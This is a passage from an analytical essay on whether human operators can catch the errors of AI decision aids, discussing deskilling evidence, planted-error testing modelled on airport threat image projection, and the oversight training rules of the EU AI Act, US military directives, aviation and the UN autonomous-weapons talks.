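When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than the 28.4% they had previously found without it. They may have lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, but it is at least as plausible that a change in the patients or the workload lowered detection rates both with and without AI. Comparing these centres with similar ones that had no AI during the same months would help to tell these explanations apart.

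The doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, which is far more unaided practice than most organisations would schedule. If the loss of skill was real, practice alone would not be enough to maintain skill, and the doctors might also need feedback on what they missed.

How much of the task the aid takes over probably matters too. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids that automated the spacecraft task to different degrees. Only people who had used the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual work. An aid that leaves some steps to operators gives them practice on every case.

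Unlike experts who have become rusty, people who never learned the task unaided have no old skill to recover. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review of AI in medical training, describes the worry that trainees will use models as answer engines, but the warnings it cites come from opinion pieces and surveys. Better evidence comes from a study in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish school students mathematics practice sessions, some with a GPT-4 chatbot. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than those without one, but 17% lower on a later unaided exam. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

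The result is a warning for short courses that introduce the aid on the first morning, although school mathematics differs greatly from reading drone video and the students were learning a subject rather than checking an aid. Recruits who always see "launcher" before they look at the vehicle may learn to recognise the label instead of the vehicle. An instructor could have them identify vehicles without Maven first, as the Berlin students did with faults.

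### Hours and false rejections

That order takes a lot of training time. The Berlin students needed about four hours to learn to find seven kinds of fault by hand, which would take up half of the Army's eight-hour course, and there are far more than seven kinds of vehicle to recognize from the air. The other changes to training take much less time. Replacing some correct practice cases with wrong ones adds almost none, and the Dutch pilots given unpredictable runs flew no longer than the others. Teaching the weaknesses of a particular model takes little of the trainee's time, but somebody has to collect and label the examples, and do it again after each major update.

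Nobody knows how often operators would need refresher training. The longest gap between training and test in the failure experiments was a week, but a soldier might not encounter a decoy until a year after training.

Interface changes add time to every case. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, a compulsory ten-second pause would add 10,000 seconds of work every hour, so a team of 20 would need about three more people to keep the same pace. Pausing only on unfamiliar inputs would add less time but would rely on a detector to recognise them.

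More false rejections can cost more than the extra time. If a change raises the catch rate by ΔC and the false rejection rate by ΔF, the earlier formula for team accuracy gives:

change in team accuracy = (1 − a)ΔC − aΔF

Suppose the aid is 95% accurate and a new course raises the catch rate from 50% to 70%, but also raises the false rejection rate from 5% to 8%. In 1,000 recommendations, the operators catch ten more errors and wrongly reject about 28 more good recommendations. Team accuracy falls by almost two percentage points, so an organisation that judged the course only by team accuracy would cancel it.

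The training course is worth keeping if a missed error is at least three times as bad as a needless rejection. This is probably true when the soldier can look again a minute later. But if the truck really is a launcher and is about to fire, a needless rejection may lead to as many deaths as a mistaken strike, and the course could do more harm than good.

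## Testing operators with planted errors, and what the rules require

An organisation can weigh a course's benefits against its drawbacks only if it knows its own operators' catch rate and false rejection rate. To calculate either rate, it has to know which recommendations were wrong, and someone has to discover natural errors first. Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester inserts a recommendation or input known to be wrong, so the right answer is recorded before the operator sees the case.

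### Designing the test

The tester first chooses which failures to plant. For the soldier, these should include a truck labelled "launcher", a launcher with no box around it, vehicles in snow, and decoys. A good score on one kind is weak evidence about the others, since the Berlin students who had learned to watch for missed alarms still followed wrong diagnoses. Most planted errors should be mistakes the aid has really made, because invented ones may be easier to spot. The tester has to stage decoys, however, because the aid's record may contain none that anybody recognised.

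Snow cases need different scoring because the aid's label may be correct. The tester can show both correct and incorrect labels in snow and compare the operator's two rates with those in the desert. An operator who rejects every label in snow has learned to distrust the aid there, but not to recognize when it is right. A better operator takes longer over those cases, or asks for a second sensor, and still accepts most of the correct labels.

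People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a test in which half the recommendations are wrong would overstate how many errors operators catch in real use. The planted errors should therefore be about as rare as real ones. The operator should have the usual workload and deadline and should not be warned about the planted errors. A rejection should count as a catch only if it comes in time to stop the action.

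### How many errors it takes

Suppose that an organisation wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an operator catches at least 90% of errors. An operator whose true catch rate is exactly 90% would catch 29 in a row with this probability:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

This is just under 5%, so 29 catches in 29 planted errors meet the standard. Twenty-eight would not, because 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052.

If the organisation waited for natural errors instead, and the aid erred 3% of the time, it would need about 970 cases to see 29 errors (29 / 0.03). A soldier who spent 72 seconds on each target would finish them in about 19 hours, but someone would have to establish what each vehicle really was. A doctor who used an aid on 20 patients a day would need almost ten weeks.

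Many good operators would fail a test that requires a perfect score. The table shows how the test changes if the organisation allows some misses.

| Misses allowed | Errors needed | Cases needed at a 3% error rate | Chance of passing with a true catch rate of 95% | Chance of passing with a true catch rate of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 970 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 1,530 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 2,030 | 41% | 98% |
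| 4 | 89 | 2,970 | 54% | over 99% |

Failing the 29-error test therefore doesn't show that an operator catches fewer than 90% of errors. The organisation has to set the number of allowed misses before the test, because a tester who kept adding cases until the tally looked good would pass operators who should fail.

Identifying a very weak operator takes far fewer planted errors. Someone who really catches 90% of errors would miss five or more out of ten in fewer than one in 500 tests, so ten planted errors are enough to identify the people who approve almost everything.

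The same assurance for each of four kinds of failure would take 116 planted errors and, at a 3% error rate, almost 3,900 cases. The organisation could instead give one decoy to each of 29 operators, which would test the group's average but not certify any individual. The errors also have to differ, because 29 pictures of the same wooden launcher mostly test whether the soldier recognises that launcher.

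Estimating the false rejection rate requires no extra cases. A test of 970 cases contains about 940 correct recommendations, enough to estimate a false rejection rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

The organisation should repeat the test after months of use, with new errors, because skill may fade and long runs of good advice may make operators check less. If one operator falls from 28 catches in 30 to 24, that could easily be chance, but a fall from 560 to 480 in 600 across a unit of 20 operators would be hard to explain that way. Nobody has established the right interval between tests for decision aids, but a large organisation could find one by retesting different groups after three, six and twelve months.

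### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports already do something like this every day with threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals that the weapon was fake, and the screener inspects the image again with the fake removed. The system records each fake as found or missed.

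*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest published analysis. It covers 1.2 million fake threats that 728 screeners saw over four years at one European airport. About 2.9% of bag images contained a fake. The average screener saw 345 fakes in half a year, which implies that they screened roughly 12,000 bags.

Buser and colleagues wanted to know how many fakes it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from luck. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long:

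new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test. In the first half-year, 93 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, so doubling the number would have raised it to about 0.82. The formula fitted the airport's data well.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.9 took 357 fakes in the first half-year and 728 in the last, more than any screener saw in that period. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, so some may have to take it because of chance.

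The rise in scores made them less reliable for telling screeners apart, because the differences between screeners shrank as the average approached and then passed 90%. The scores may have risen because screeners became better at finding weapons or because they became familiar with the pictures, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The airport also ran covert tests, recruiting people to try to smuggle real forbidden items through. Screeners found 79% of the items in 1,184 tests. Those who were better at finding fakes were also better at finding real items. A fake-image score one standard deviation higher went with an increase from 79% to about 85% in the share of real items found. This is good evidence that planted errors measure a real ability. But screeners scored higher on fakes than on real items, so an airport shouldn't assume that a screener who finds 90% of fakes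 would find 90% of bombs.

The main gap in the airport's data is false alarms. Screeners reject many bags for legitimate reasons, such as a large bottle of water, and the system did not separate these rejections from mistakes. Buser and colleagues could therefore not tell whether a high scorer was good at spotting threats or just rejected a lot of bags. The US aviation regulator's *Test and Evaluation Plan* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) had already proposed comparing hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for real and fake threats. Some systems for checked luggage insert stored images of whole bags. These can include harmless bags, which allows the airport to count false alarms.

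Testing is easier with a decision aid because the operator accepts or rejects each recommendation, and the tester can plant both wrong recommendations and correct ones from verified cases.

### Objections to planting errors

Operators may learn to recognise planted errors instead of real ones. In Riz à Porta and colleagues' *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images from their own airport with fake threats inserted, and 34% of the images looked wrong in some way. The figure was 65% for fakes projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those projected into bags. Some weapons seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others lay in plain view on top of a purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to put them.

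This can inflate scores considerably. Screeners at that airport found 88% of fakes. If they found every one that looked wrong, they found only about 82% of the rest:

(0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66 ≈ 0.82

A screener who searches for odd edges and floating guns may also pay less attention to real weapons, which have neither. The remedy is to keep changing the images. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least a tenth of its images every year, and the researchers recommend replacing the easy ones first. *Covert Testing*, from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes a similar practice, in which testers start again with harder methods once officers consistently discover the old ones. According to GAO, the US government's auditor, the agency uses covert tests and annual reviews of how well officers carry out procedures, as well as fake images.

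Planting errors also makes the aid look worse than it is. If an aid errs in 3% of cases and a tester plants errors in another 2%, operators see errors in 5%. If the aid errs only once in 1,000 cases, the same planting makes its error rate look 21 times higher. Operators may then check more, which is welcome, but they may also reject more good advice. An organisation that plants errors only during an annual test also measures alertness that may not last after the test.

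Airports avoid this by planting fakes all the time, so screeners always work under test conditions. The airports treat the extra alertness as a benefit. If a soldier makes 50 decisions an hour, planting errors in 2% of cases would mean one planted error an hour, which would take about 72 seconds of the soldier's time. The soldier would see 29 in less than four eight-hour days. Telling operators after each decision whether the error was planted would help them keep the aid's real record separate from the planted errors.

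Feedback can also mislead operators. Buser and colleagues warn that when the system reports that no fake was present, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A soldier who gets used to planted decoys could make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real warning as another test.

The most serious objection concerns live use. A fake gun in an X-ray image can't hurt anyone, but an operator who accepts a fake target may start a real strike. Suppose that operators accept 30% of planted targets and that the software meant to block those strikes fails once in 1,000 times. Planting 1,000 targets would then cause 0.3 strikes on average:

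1,000 × 0.30 × 0.001 = 0.3

No commander should accept that risk. Armed forces can instead plant errors in exercises, or replay recorded video on equipment with no connection to weapons, but soldiers then know they aren't at war. Hospitals have more freedom to test people during real work, because they can mix scans from patients whose diagnosis is already known into a radiologist's list, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and withdraw the reports before anyone acts on them. Planting a wrong drug dose in a live prescription would be much harder to justify.

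### Checklists and tests

Regulators could require tests of this kind, or something much less demanding. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, describe a range of options, from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the operator has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and that the system has a stop button. In an experiment, operators would monitor the system for a set time, and researchers would record whether the operators detected bad outputs and correctly overrode them.

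A checklist for human oversight can miss whether operators will use the controls they have. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists ways to verify oversight, and one is to confirm that a person can take control of the system at any time. The USS John S. McCain would have passed that check because its emergency button worked, but its crew didn't press it.

Langer and colleagues see obstacles to experiments. Running them requires specialists, the results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it is unclear whether an organisation should repeat them after every software update or change of staff. Fairness is especially hard to score because its definitions can't all be met at once.

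As a compromise, they propose starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but an organisation with poor operators could still get a clear result on paper. It would be safer to choose the test based on the possible harm. A scheduling tool may need only the checklist, but a tool that proposes targets or diagnoses should need the experiment however good the paperwork looks. For scoring, researchers can use the signal detection method from earlier work by Langer, Baum and Schlicker.

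Langer and colleagues warn that without a testable standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. The table compares what the main rules require of operators.

| Rule | Hours | Content | Understanding | Measured ability to catch failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (2024 wording) | No | No | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (2024 wording) | No | In outline | Yes | No |
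| EU AI Act, Article 26 (2024 wording) | No | No | Yes, as "competence" | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | No | In outline | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | No | In outline | Yes | No |
| Draft elements on autonomous weapons (December 2025) | No | In outline | Yes | No |
| US airline pilot training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Medical device rules | Rarely | Set by the manufacturer | Partly | Only in a sample of users |

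### The EU AI Act

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". It has applied since February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and national governments encourage AI literacy training. Neither version specifies training hours, a syllabus or a test.

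Articles 14 and 26 concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and much of medicine. Article 14 is mainly about design. The company that supplies the system must enable the people who oversee it to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and "unexpected performance", interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The company must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

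This list is close to the abilities a planted-error test would measure, but the verb is "enable", so a supplier could meet the requirement with a clear screen and a good manual even if operators went on to miss most errors. Baum and Laux read the law more strictly, as demanding genuine preparedness and a capacity to intervene effectively. A court that agreed with them would need evidence of what operators can do.

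For systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate verification is a stronger safeguard than awareness of bias, though two people who look at the same misleading image can make the same mistake.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These correspond to the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. Article 26 sets no standard for competence, so a hospital could accept a course certificate as proof or run a test.

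The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The delay leaves time to write technical standards that include a test of operators. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would protect a patient whose radiologist follows bad advice but not the driver of the soldier's truck.

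### Military rules

The main American rule on autonomy in weapon systems is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Training must help them understand how a system's autonomy works, and its capabilities and limits, under realistic conditions. The directive also covers weapons that suggest targets for a person to choose from, but it may not cover software that only proposes targets on a map.

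The directive requires rigorous testing of the weapon, including against opponents who adapt, but sets no minimum share of errors the crew must catch. Realistic trials with ordinary soldiers can still expose weak crews, as the 2006 Patriot test did, but the Army fielded Patriot anyway.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US launched in 2023, is broader because it covers military AI in general, including decision aids. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. They quote its provision that states should train people who use or approve the use of military AI to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" and to mitigate automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't define "sufficiently". A short experiment like the one at West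 Point would be a cheap way to start measuring whether training achieves these aims.

### Pilots and medical devices

Aviation rules are much more demanding. To fly a large airliner, a pilot must pass a practical test for a type rating, a qualification specific to that type of aircraft. US rules set 120 hours of classroom instruction for airline pilots new to large jets, but airlines with an approved alternative programme can use demonstrated proficiency instead of fixed hours. Pilots then have regular checks in which they must handle failures such as the loss of an engine.

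These checks come close to measuring how well pilots handle failures. But Casner and colleagues found that examiners usually announce the failure first, and then the check doesn't test whether pilots notice it.

Differences training, for pilots who move between versions of the same aircraft, can be much lighter. The US regulator grades it from level A, which a pilot can complete by reading, to level E, which requires a full simulator or the aircraft itself. The original course for the 737 MAX was at level B. Before the MAX returned to service, the regulator required airlines to run sessions with a planted error, a false reading from the type of sensor that had triggered MCAS in the crashes that killed 346 people.

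Medical device rules test the product more than the person who will use it. EU law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of mistakes in use and to state any special training that users need. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration's guidance recommends that manufacturers of devices where a mistake could cause serious harm watch at least 15 people from each group of users perform the critical tasks. If all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%:

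1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

Such a study can expose a confusing button, but it gives a hospital little evidence about whether its own radiologists will catch the aid's errors two years later. Training rules generally don't set fixed hours, but American mammography is a partial exception. Doctors need eight hours of training before they interpret a new kind of breast image on their own, though this requirement doesn't extend to software that helps to read the images.

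Airport screening is the clearest case of a rule tied to the ability itself. At many European airports, a screener who finds too few fake weapons must retrain and pass an image test before returning to work. The rule doesn't include a false alarm rate, and it applies to people searching for weapons rather than checking an aid's output. But it shows that a regulator can require thousands of workers to show a measured ability during their ordinary shifts.

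### The talks in Geneva

The only current UN negotiations that might produce such a requirement for soldiers are about autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument. The elements define an autonomous weapon as one "capable of" selecting and attacking targets without its operator intervening.

A decision aid that waits for a person's approval seems to fall outside this description. But in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that the word "capable" could cover parts of a wider network simply because they can contribute to choosing or attacking a target. Software like Maven might then count as a component if an autonomous weapon could use its output. Sari doubts that the wording settles whether states intended this.

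An earlier draft from December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states should train operators to understand the capabilities and limits of a weapon's autonomous functions in expected circumstances, give them understandable interfaces, and prevent or reduce automation bias as much as possible. It also calls for testing, with realistic simulations. All of these provisions use the word "should", and none involves counting the failures that operators catch.

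The text changed before its adoption. In August 2026, ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the requirements for human judgement and control and for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". These tests would show whether the weapon was predictable and reliable, which is necessary for control, but they wouldn't show what its crew can do. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down".

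Governments disagreed about it too. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide its form. Another United Nations transcript records Turkey joining the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations.

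JURIST reported that the US, Russia and other states blocked the mandate for a binding treaty at the November 2026 review conference, which they could do because the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus. The US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and will then recommend whether it should be legally binding.

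The group could use those two years to add a requirement that states test crews with planted failures before deployment and at regular intervals, and keep the results. Each state could choose its own method and threshold, as Russia wants. The group then wouldn't have to agree on a single pass mark, which would be difficult because missile crews may have seconds to decide while planners have hours. The harder part would be persuading states to share the results, since an enemy who learned that crews caught few decoys would know to build them.
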